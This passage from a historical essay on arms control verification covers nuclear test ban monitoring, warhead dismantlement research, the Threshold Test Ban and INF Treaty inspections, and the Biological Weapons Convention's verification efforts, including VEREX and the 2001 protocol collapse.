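The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. América TeVé's *ONU destaca negativa de potencias nucleares a ratificar prohibición de ensayos*, a translated Associated Press report from late summer 2026, gives the position:

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel |
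| Not signed | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Ratified, then withdrew ratification in 2023 | Russia |

Tonga's ratification that summer brought the number of parties to 179. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both countries deny.

The monitoring system works despite this. By November 2021 the preparatory organisation in Vienna had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities. Ringdal and his colleagues report that the system detected the Indian and Pakistani explosions of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and they conclude that this confirms the treaty's verification provisions are adequate. But all three governments announced their tests, so these detections are weak evidence of how well the system would detect a test that a government tried to hide.

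Money is also a problem. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that in August 2026 the European Union urged countries to pay their arrears and expressed concern about a flat budget. The organisation still planned to hold an on-site inspection exercise in Namibia later that year.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty after the monitoring system had been growing and improving for more than twenty years. Good monitoring was evidently not enough to keep Russia committed. But the system has outlasted the political agreement that produced it, and it would still record most nuclear tests if a government resumed them.

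### Checking that warheads are gone

Since the 1990s scientists have also studied how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, although no government has agreed to let foreigners check this. It is harder than recording an explosion because inspectors have to confirm that an object is a warhead, follow it through the dismantlement plant, and check that nobody has diverted the nuclear material. They must do this without learning how the warhead works, because the host wants to keep its secrets and the knowledge could help other countries build a bomb.

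One solution is an information barrier. A sealed instrument measures the radiation from a closed container and compares it with the radiation expected from a warhead, but the inspector sees only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the instrument does not leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to show green.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed ways for the agency to check nuclear material from weapons without revealing secrets. The project ended in 2002, and nobody put the methods into use. Britain and Norway later studied warhead dismantlement together in the UK–Norway Initiative. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification then brought in more countries, with and without nuclear weapons. France and Germany have held joint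 exercises called NuDiVe.

*Conference on Disarmament*, a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), says these projects show that countries can work together on critical verification problems without compromising sensitive information. That claim is fair about procedures, but exercises reveal less about cheating because the participants want them to succeed. They also begin with a warhead that the host has declared, and even a perfect check of its dismantlement would not reveal another one hidden elsewhere. The Soviet government pointed out this problem in 1955.

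### The proposal by Brazil and Norway

Several governments want a permanent body for this work. VERTIC suggested in 2017 that a scientific group modelled on the seismologists' group could start in the early 2020s. It cited Dahlman's view that experts can usefully prepare before political negotiations, even when no one has committed to starting them. He thought the seismologists' link to an official conference had mattered because it let governments invest in stations and tests as well as send people to meetings.

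Brazil and Norway took up the idea. Their representatives, Marcelo Paz Saraiva Camara and Jørn Osmundsen, explained it in Vienna in June 2024, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). The group would include experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, who would preserve existing knowledge, develop technical tools for future agreements and train specialists in more countries. The two diplomats said that advancing verification work was neither a substitute for nuclear disarmament nor a prerequisite for it.

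The two halves of this formula address different worries. Countries that want rapid disarmament fear that the nuclear powers will use research as a reason to wait. The nuclear powers may fear that once experts have produced a method, other countries will press them to use it. American officers had the same fear after the 1958 test-ban conference. By calling the work neither a substitute nor a prerequisite, the sponsors allowed both kinds of country to support the group.

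Governments adopted the 1996 test ban treaty while its monitoring system was still incomplete, which supports the claim that research need not be a prerequisite. This claim is compatible with VERTIC's view that effective verification is an essential precondition for a world without nuclear weapons, because VERTIC is describing a working system at the end of disarmament, while the sponsors were talking about research before disarmament begins. The promise that research will not become a substitute is harder to keep, because it depends on how governments use the group, which its members cannot control.

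A more serious weakness in the comparison is that the seismologists knew what their network had to detect. Osmundsen and Camara said the new group would develop approaches to problems that might come up in future negotiations, rather than design a specific verification regime. VERTIC had recommended that such a group make no political assumptions about which disarmament steps states should or will take, and participants in its workshops wanted a definition of which stage of disarmament the experts would study.

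Unless they assume some treaty limit, the experts will have no defined violation to look for, as at the surprise attack conference. They could, for example, assume that a country with 500 declared warheads agrees to dismantle 50 a year, and work out how many containers inspectors must check to be 90 per cent sure of detecting one dummy. Seismologists could test their network openly on the earthquakes that happen every day, but the warhead experts would have no similar supply of test cases, because real warheads are secret.

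The proposal has moved slowly through the United Nations, but with wide support. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that the second group of governmental experts in the table below had up to 25 participants and considered the idea among other matters. The UN General Assembly's *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) records the December 2024 vote. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the resolution that created the group, and PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire* reports its status in October 2026.

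| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | The General Assembly asks for a first group of governmental experts on disarmament verification, by 175 votes to none |
| December 2019 | It asks for a second group, to consider a scientific and technical body |
| 2023 | The second group reports by consensus, and the Assembly asks for governments' views on creating the body |
| December 2024 | It asks for written views, by 164 votes to 1 with one abstention |
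| 2025 | It creates the Group of Scientific and Technical Experts |
| By October 2026 | The United Nations has designated 21 experts |
| Session opening in 2029 | The group reports, and the Assembly may extend its work |

The experts are starting work in a poor political climate. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The seismologists of 1976 also had to wait, and their first mandate was shorter than the new group's.

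## The Threshold Test Ban and the INF Treaty

The seismologists who began meeting in Geneva in 1976 were preparing to verify a ban that governments had not agreed on. In two other cold war agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the limits first and finished the verification system afterwards. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, but they took sixteen years to agree on how to verify it. In 1987 they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), a class of ground-launched missiles. American inspectors began work in the Soviet Union the following summer, about 21 months before one of their main instruments was ready.

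### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It prohibits tests of more than 150 kilotons and entered into force on 11 December 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each country announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit until ratification. For the next fourteen years, both governments said they were observing the limit, but they had no agreed way to measure whether a test exceeded it.

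Under a complete ban, seismologists only have to detect an explosion and show that it was nuclear, but under a threshold they must also measure its yield. Weapons designers cannot predict yields exactly, and the Nuclear Museum notes that Soviet negotiators raised the possibility of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit by accident. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

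The original protocol also required each government to describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two explosions in each distinct area, so that the other side's seismologists could calibrate their estimates. But the governments would exchange this information only when they ratified the treaty. Although the United States later gave uncertain measurements as a reason for not ratifying, it could not get the data that would have reduced the uncertainty without ratification.

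### Why Soviet tests looked too large

Seismologists estimate yield from a distance by converting an explosion's magnitude into kilotons, using a curve based on explosions of known size. American seismologists knew the yields of American tests, most of which took place in Nevada, but had few reliable figures for Soviet ones.

The Nevada curve overestimated yields at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, because hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic signal than the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk. A 150-kiloton explosion measures about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, according to relations that seismologists have since fitted for the two sites. An analyst who applied the Nevada curve to the Soviet signal would estimate about 470 kilotons, so a test at the limit would look like a gross violation.

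American officials corrected for this effect, but many outside seismologists disagreed with them about the size of the correction. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation of the treaty. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, later recomputed the magnitudes of all known Soviet tests at two sites, with a correction for each recording station. He also adjusted the magnitudes of explosions of announced yield from around the world to match conditions in one part of the Semipalatinsk site. This gave him a curve that suited Soviet rock but did not depend only on Soviet figures.

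Earlier American administrations had considered distant seismic measurements precise enough for this treaty. The Reagan administration raised the requirement from "adequate" to "effective" verification, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, and decided that seismic estimates did not meet it. It did so even though seismology was improving. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) describe considerable research on yield estimation since 1974, which they trace to the signing of the treaty.

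Some specialists thought calibration at the Soviet site could reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3. A test measured at 150 kilotons would then probably have a true yield between 115 and 195 kilotons. Whether an error of that size matters depends on what a country could learn from a 195-kiloton test but not from a legal one.

### The private stations of 1986

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that scientists from each country would set up three seismic stations around the other's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the purpose as showing that verification was not an obstacle to a testing moratorium or ban. The scientists also hoped to improve yield estimates under the 150-kiloton limit.

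Researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, as Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The project's scientists included James Brune, whose comparison of surface waves had come too late for the negotiators of 1963 to use.

On the same day, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party backed the project in its *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), following a memo from senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers. The Committee told the Foreign Ministry to inform the Americans of the government's support, and put Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, in charge of the Soviet side. It also ordered publicity, including an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from a station.

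This document is good evidence that Soviet leaders adopted the project, but weaker evidence that the scientists changed the leaders' minds. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, so it had a use for American scientists who said a ban could be verified. Soviet openness also had limits. In July Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who had begun the talks with the Academy, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Moscow had not decided whether Americans could record Soviet tests after the moratorium. He thought the Soviet government might not want the Americans to measure the explosions precisely.

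By October the American government was refusing to let Soviet scientists visit the equipment sites in the United States because the scientists did not represent the Soviet government, the Los Angeles Times reported. Velikhov said the project was private because Washington had not proposed a joint one, according to the newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* in Papers Past.

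An editorial at the time found it encouraging that Moscow had approved the stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification of a test ban (Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging*). The timing is weak evidence that the stations led to the agreement, because the American government had been pressing for better measurement of Soviet tests since 1983. Moscow was also becoming more open in other areas, and the stations may have been a result of this change as much as a cause of it. In September 1986 it signed the Stockholm Document, which allowed foreign officers to inspect large military exercises in Europe and gave the host no right to refuse.

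The project gave Soviet officials practice in hosting foreign instruments. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the stations were. Soviet officials then expressed interest in keeping the three stations and adding five more, according to Physics Today. There is much less evidence that the project affected the Reagan administration, which continued to prefer a different method of measurement.

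### The Joint Verification Experiment

That method was hydrodynamic, meaning it tracked the shock wave through the rock close to the bomb. The American version, CORRTEX, used a cable lowered into a hole near the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how quickly it shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so scientists could calculate the yield if they also knew the properties of the surrounding rock. The calculation did not depend on the rock hundreds of kilometres away, which had caused the dispute over Soviet tests.

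In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats with the stalled treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to compare their methods of measuring yield on two nuclear explosions. After their summit that December, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had their governments prepare the experiment. Scientists from both countries measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

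The White House said in a statement on 14 September (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. It issued the statement on the day of the second explosion and had favoured the method for years. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used the Soviet explosion to examine the rival seismic method. They combined measurements of surface and body waves and estimated the yield at 113 kilotons. They used calibration curves from earlier work, so they could not have fitted the curves to this explosion. But one test could not show how often seismic estimates would be wrong.

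CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners place a cable beside it, so it cannot detect a secret explosion. This was a minor drawback for a 150-kiloton limit, because seismologists had known since the 1960s that they could detect much smaller explosions almost anywhere.

In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols that provided for hydrodynamic measurement, seismic monitoring and on-site inspection, and they ratified the treaty that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the ratification to the experiment's success. The experiment did bring about this last step, but the two governments had accepted the limit long before, and they arranged the experiment after deciding to resolve the dispute. The experiment gave the Reagan administration the method it had demanded, but seismologists might have provided sufficient measurements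 years earlier if both sides had exchanged calibration data.

### Why a total ban was easier to verify

In November 1981, President Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, and the United States was preparing to base new missiles in Western Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in 1983. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle that each country could keep 100 warheads on such missiles, with none in Europe, which would have limited the Soviet Union to 33 SS-20s.

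The agreement left verification mostly unsettled. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) reports that the two leaders accepted data exchanges, observation of missile destruction and on-site inspection of the missiles that remained. Soviet negotiators were reluctant to discuss the details that winter. The United States did not present a full set of verification provisions until March 1987.

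On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev accepted the elimination of all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This made verification simpler. If the treaty had allowed 33 SS-20s, the Soviet Union could legally have kept crews, repair shops, spare parts and a production line for them. An inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to determine whether it was one of the 33. Under a complete ban, any SS-20 found after the destruction period would be a violation. A ban on production and flight tests would also make a hidden force harder to maintain.

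American negotiators had told the Soviets in April that a total ban would ease verification. After Gorbachev accepted one, they dropped their demand to station inspectors at missile plants. A State Department spokeswoman explained that the plants would have to be dismantled anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. But it turned out that one Soviet plant would keep making a missile that resembled the SS-20.

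### American demands after Moscow said yes

The American proposal of March 1987 included continuous monitoring of declared facilities and short-notice inspections of places where the other side suspected a violation. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls this an "any time and place" proposal and reports that the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting it.

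The Soviet draft treaty of April left out the American plan's inspections of suspect sites but went further in other respects. It would have given Soviet inspectors access to American military bases in third countries and to private factories working under government contract. Soviet officials publicly claimed that their approach was more demanding.

In August, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy asked to rule out short-notice inspections of suspect sites in areas where inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that this opposition was the main reason for scaling back the American plan, and that the total ban was a secondary reason.

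The State Department denied that it had softened its position and attributed the change to the total ban. American negotiators had made the same argument before Gorbachev agreed, so it was not simply an excuse. But a total ban does not explain why the agencies wanted to keep inspectors away from particular places. Those requests are better evidence that the government now saw drawbacks in its own proposal.

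Some American officials may never have wanted the Soviet Union to accept "anywhere, anytime" inspections. A participant in the negotiations wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that opponents of a treaty within the administration had argued for such inspections because they were unrealistic. Time also reported that some hard-liners had expected the demand to make Moscow refuse. Others probably wanted strict inspections but had not thought through what they would mean in the United States. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, an American participant recalls that under the American proposal, Soviet inspectors could have demanded to search a breakfast cereal factory, which Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council called the "Fruit Loops problem".

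American demands for strict inspection therefore did not reliably show how much inspection the United States needed. Washington could make these demands without risking its own secrets as long as Moscow refused them. Once Moscow accepted, officials had to weigh the chance of catching a Soviet violation against what Soviet inspectors might learn.

### The inspections in the treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. FAS's *INF Treaty Mission*, a chapter of the American inspection agency's official history, describes five kinds of inspection:

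| Inspection | What inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted missiles and equipment at declared sites |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles, launchers and support equipment |
| Closeout | Confirmed that missile activity at a site had stopped |
| Short-notice | Looked for banned items at declared sites, up to 20 times a year for three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five |
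| Portal monitoring | Watched the gates and perimeter of one plant in each country around the clock |

The short-notice visits covered only declared sites, 130 in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. If American inspectors had chosen 20 different Soviet sites at random each year, they would have had a 15 per cent chance of visiting any particular site in a given year and a 39 per cent chance over three years. They could improve these odds by following up suspicious satellite images. The inspections could not find a missile hidden at an undeclared site, so the United States had to rely on satellites and other national technical means to detect one.

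The agreement on portal monitoring arose from a technical problem at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant west of the Urals that had assembled SS-20s. The Soviet Union intended the plant to keep assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar-looking first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Someone watching from outside the gate could not tell which missile a closed wagon contained.

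Soviet negotiators proposed that American inspectors weigh and measure the wagons and use imaging equipment to see the dimensions of the missiles inside. The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year. The United States had to accept Soviet inspectors in return for the right to send its own, so it offered a plant in Magna, Utah, for monitoring, although the problem at Votkinsk did not exist there.

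The first American team arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988 without CargoScan, the machine for imaging the missiles. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it was the only part of the verification system behind schedule, partly because it was complex and partly because the two sides were still working out how to use it. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace. The governments signed detailed procedures for portal monitoring in December 1989, and the inspectors had CargoScan working by the end of March 1990, after changes to meet Soviet concerns (FAS). Until then, they could weigh and measure wagons and have canisters opened.

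### Did earlier research make the INF Treaty possible?

Henrietta Toivanen argues in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017), a case study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that technical preparation had an important effect on the treaty. She writes that researchers had developed its verification approaches before negotiators raised the subject, so the methods were available when politics changed. The research had this effect only "after a period of latency", she adds. Livermore is a weapons laboratory that works on verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct.

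Some of the timing supports her. In April 1988, four months after the signing, Soviet and American officials examined a full-scale model of the Votkinsk equipment in Albuquerque, New Mexico, according to FAS. Engineers had probably begun work on it before the treaty existed. Pacific-Sierra Research's *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection*, a study for the American government, discusses limits on Soviet missiles that were still proposals. The Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero* gives a general reason for such preparation: policy can change almost overnight, while experts may need years to show that a verification method works. Less than five months passed between Gorbachev's acceptance of a total ban and the signing, too little time to invent and test a complicated instrument.

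There is also a strong case that politics came first. American governments had proposed on-site inspection for more than thirty years, and Moscow had mostly refused. Counting missiles at a base and watching workers destroy them required little new technology. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how Soviet leaders accepted very unequal reductions because they thought the treaty served the national interest. Savranskaya and Blanton, who wrote the paper, see the treaty as what Moscow could salvage from Gorbachev's much larger plan to abolish nuclear weapons.

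The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that verification methods would go unused until Soviet policy changed. Minutes from Moscow or Washington could help distinguish them if they showed a leader accepting a limit because experts had demonstrated a method, or refusing one because no method existed. Laboratory records could show which instruments were working before July 1987 and which were finished only because negotiators asked for them.

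If earlier research shaped the treaty's terms, negotiators should have included what experts could verify and avoided what they could not. Consistent with this, they let each country remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, so inspectors never had to confirm that a warhead had been destroyed. But this also let each government reuse the warheads' valuable material, so the choice does not show that negotiators made it because they lacked verification technology.

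CargoScan is the clearest case of a method that was not ready when governments wanted it. The treaty took effect anyway, and inspectors used simpler checks for 21 months. If the treaty had depended on CargoScan, the governments would probably have waited or changed the terms for Votkinsk. Toivanen's claim that preparation improved the treaty and helped governments act quickly is plausible. The stronger claim, that governments could not have made the treaty without that preparation, would need an example of a provision that both sides wanted and only earlier research had made possible.

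## The Biological Weapons Convention and its later verification study

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes. It has never had inspectors, whereas American inspectors began work in the Soviet Union within seven months of the signing of the INF Treaty. The convention's members did not ask experts to study how to verify it until 1991.

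### A ban without inspectors

The convention leaves its members to police each other. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other members or ask the UN Security Council to investigate (Ward, 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). The Soviet Union could use its Security Council veto to block any investigation of itself.

Governments accepted this weak arrangement for several reasons. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the signing, so the United States gave up little more by joining. Many officers doubted that such slow and unpredictable weapons were much use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still opposed foreign inspection on its territory. Britain, which had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, thought that nobody could verify a ban in the usual sense but that an unverified ban was better than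 none. Governments left chemical weapons to a later convention, which provided for inspectors and was not finished until 1992.

The wording of the ban also makes compliance hard to inspect. It covers biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so whether a culture of anthrax is legal depends on what its owner wants it for. Unlike the experts at the 1958 surprise attack conference, an inspector would have a defined violation to look for, but couldn't see it directly. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

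### The mandate and methods of VEREX

At a review conference in September 1991, some governments wanted to negotiate a legal agreement to strengthen the convention. According to Ward, the United States blocked this because it thought no international system could verify compliance, but accepted a group of government experts, known as VEREX, as a compromise. The group was open to any member state and met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993, under the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth.

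VEREX's mandate, according to its *Report* (1993), was to identify and examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts had to assess whether each measure could show that a country was making or keeping biological agents without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. They judged the measures by six criteria. Three concerned effectiveness: how much good information a measure would provide, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, and whether it could resolve doubts about compliance. The other three concerned the staff and equipment needed, the financial, legal and safety implications, and the effects on research, industry and trade secrets.

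The experts examined 21 measures. Some would work from outside a site:

| Measure | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning scientific publications | Helps inspectors choose sites | Governments and firms do not publish everything |
| Mandatory declarations | Provide a baseline for other checks | No country is likely to declare a banned activity |
| Satellites | Cover wide areas and help check other information | Biological work has few distinctive outward signs |
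| Aircraft | Might distinguish banned from permitted work at an open-air test site | Low chance of detecting a violation |
| Sampling near a site | Could be useful around open-air test sites | Low chance of a relevant sample, and possibly a very high risk of false results |

Other measures required access to the site. Inspectors could interview staff, look for key equipment, audit records, take samples or examine medical evidence. Instruments or resident staff could also monitor a plant continuously.

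### What VEREX found

The experts agreed that no single measure could show conclusively whether a country was breaking the convention. They then studied five example combinations to see whether measures would achieve more together than the sum of what each achieved alone. One combined declarations, information-sharing between countries, satellites and visual inspection. A declaration might state, for example, that a plant makes animal vaccine, and a visitor could then check whether its equipment suited that purpose.

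Some combinations of measures improved the information and the chance of resolving doubts. But they could not remove every weakness of the individual measures, and sometimes made those weaknesses worse. The experts did not recommend a verification system, because that was outside their mandate, but they concluded that some measures would help strengthen the convention.

This answered only part of the capability question. VEREX gave no detection threshold and no probability of catching a violator, so a government could not tell from its report how large a secret programme might go undetected. The experts admitted difficulty in accurately assessing the feasibility and effectiveness of all 21 measures. Many measures also required an agreed list of dangerous agents, which they thought would be hard to draw up. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, which is fair with regard to detection.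 VEREX gave diplomats almost no numbers, unlike the experts of 1958, who had given them firm numbers based on very little evidence.

The group heard about two practical trials, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This is useful evidence about protecting trade secrets, although it comes from only two trials and from the governments that ran them. It is weaker evidence about whether inspectors could detect a violation, because neither trial tested them against a host that was hiding a weapons programme.

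### Negotiating a protocol

In September 1994 the members held a special conference to consider the report. The conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) noted that this was the members' first opportunity to combine the report with political considerations.

The American position had changed by then, but not because of VEREX. Ward writes that the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought that more openness could still deter violations. The two administrations therefore largely agreed about what verification could do but disagreed about whether that was adequate. In Ward's view, VEREX was mainly a "convenient placeholder" for supporters of negotiations while they waited for American policy to change.

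The conference created an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. The group was to consider the measures in the VEREX report where appropriate, according to the mandate quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025). The mandate also covered definitions of the convention's terms, which Russia had insisted on, and measures to promote trade and scientific cooperation, which the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, had demanded.

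Negotiations began in 1995. By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of disputed passages in square brackets. Tóth, who chaired this group too, replaced it that March with a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would declare certain biological facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and members could ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the compromise on 25 July, the third day of the group's last session. He told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text even with changes (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Few governments wanted to continue without the Americans, and the session ended in August without agreement even on a final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001).

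### The objections to the protocol

The objections about dual-use equipment and small quantities were technical. The other four in the table were political or commercial.

| Subject | Who objected | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use equipment | United States | Almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, so nobody could list them all |
| Small quantities | Ward, the deputy head of the American delegation until 2001 | A few kilograms could kill thousands of people, and equipment in one room could produce them |
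| False accusations | United States | Rivals could make unfounded claims about a firm that hid trade secrets from visitors |
| Trade secrets | United States | Visitors could infer a firm's capacity or methods from what they saw |
| Biodefence | United States | Declarations and visits could expose defences against biological attack |
| Export controls | China, Iran, India, Pakistan and others | The protocol should end the controls that Western countries coordinated through the Australia Group |

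The technical case against relying on routine visits was strong. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities. If there were 10,000 and inspectors visited 100 a year at random, each facility would have a 1 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. Under the INF Treaty, the equivalent figure for a declared Soviet missile site was 15 per cent, and inspectors knew what a banned missile looked like.

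Mahley went further and claimed that the protocol would do little to deter a government from cheating, which is less certain. Supporters hoped that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less confident that it could keep a weapons programme secret. His argument about random visits does not apply to an investigation that starts from a specific suspicion, such as one raised by an unexplained outbreak of disease. He wanted the protocol to allow investigations of outbreaks, which Russia and China opposed.

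The political objections also affected how well the system could work. Mahley acknowledged that the compromise already included several American demands on biodefence, but complained that exemptions from declaration would let a cheat hide illegal work. The United States therefore wanted more protection for its own facilities while criticising the gaps that such protection left elsewhere. Mahley replied that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have provided accurate and complete information.

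Other governments had their own reasons to limit inspection. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. Russia proposed permitted quantities of dangerous agents, below which inspectors would presume that a facility complied. Ward suspected that Russia was protecting an illegal programme, and pointed out that a few kilograms could be enough for an attack.

Ward argues that the negotiations would have failed even without the American rejection. In May 2001 China, Iran and Pakistan had asked to return to the old draft, and Iran had made its agreement conditional on the rules for trade. His evidence includes official working papers, but he had been part of the American delegation, and the United States took the blame. Mahley himself said that other delegations had expressed support for the compromise. Some Americans disagreed with Mahley. *The Biological Weapons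 Convention* (2001), his testimony to Congress two weeks before the speech, is published with a note on another witness, James Leonard, who thought that even an imperfect protocol would improve American security. Under the consensus rules Iran or Russia could have blocked the protocol, but after the American rejection on 25 July nobody could find out whether they would have.

### The working group of 2025 and 2026

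Members put verification back on their agenda only in December 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven subjects, along with scientific developments and international cooperation.

The BWC working group is close to agreeing on a text, but the text would not create a verification system. About half of the draft was agreed when the December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie puts the share at 93.5 per cent after the August 2026 session, including passages agreed only informally. The agreed passages are all provisional until members accept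 the whole document. The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027.

The draft would set up another working group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. In August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding", and delegates were still arguing about whether any future arrangements could be binding. By the last day they had agreed on most of the new group's topics. Experts also disagree about what verification of the convention means. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, got different answers from experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States.

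The draft would also create a permanent science and technology advisory mechanism. Its experts would serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They would report to members every year through a review group and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects. VEREX ended with its 1993 report, so it could not update its findings as biology changed. The new body could keep members informed of such changes, although it would cover science relevant to the whole convention rather than verification in particular.

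Even the mechanism for scientific advice has become part of a political bargain, since members are negotiating it together with one for international cooperation. In August they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States held out against the other delegations on how to choose the scientific experts. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if members cannot agree in December.

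### What the early ban achieved and cost

Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading widely over the past half-century. It gave governments a clear legal rule, and any country that built such weapons had to hide them. But the convention's effect is hard to separate from that of military doubts about the weapons, since the United States gave up its programme before the convention opened for signature.

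The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, near a secret military facility. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and other countries had no right to send investigators. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme there, but Ward reports that Russian negotiators later repeated the story about meat.

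Inspectors might not have proved the violation either. British and American specialists toured four Soviet institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that they had seen weapons work, but their hosts denied it. Still, the Soviet programme was far larger than the single room that worried Ward, and regular visits would have made it harder to run. A prompt investigation at Sverdlovsk could have tested the official explanation while the evidence was fresh. Western governments learned most about the programme from defectors, beginning with microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Russia later proposed barring investigators under the protocol from considering evidence from defectors.

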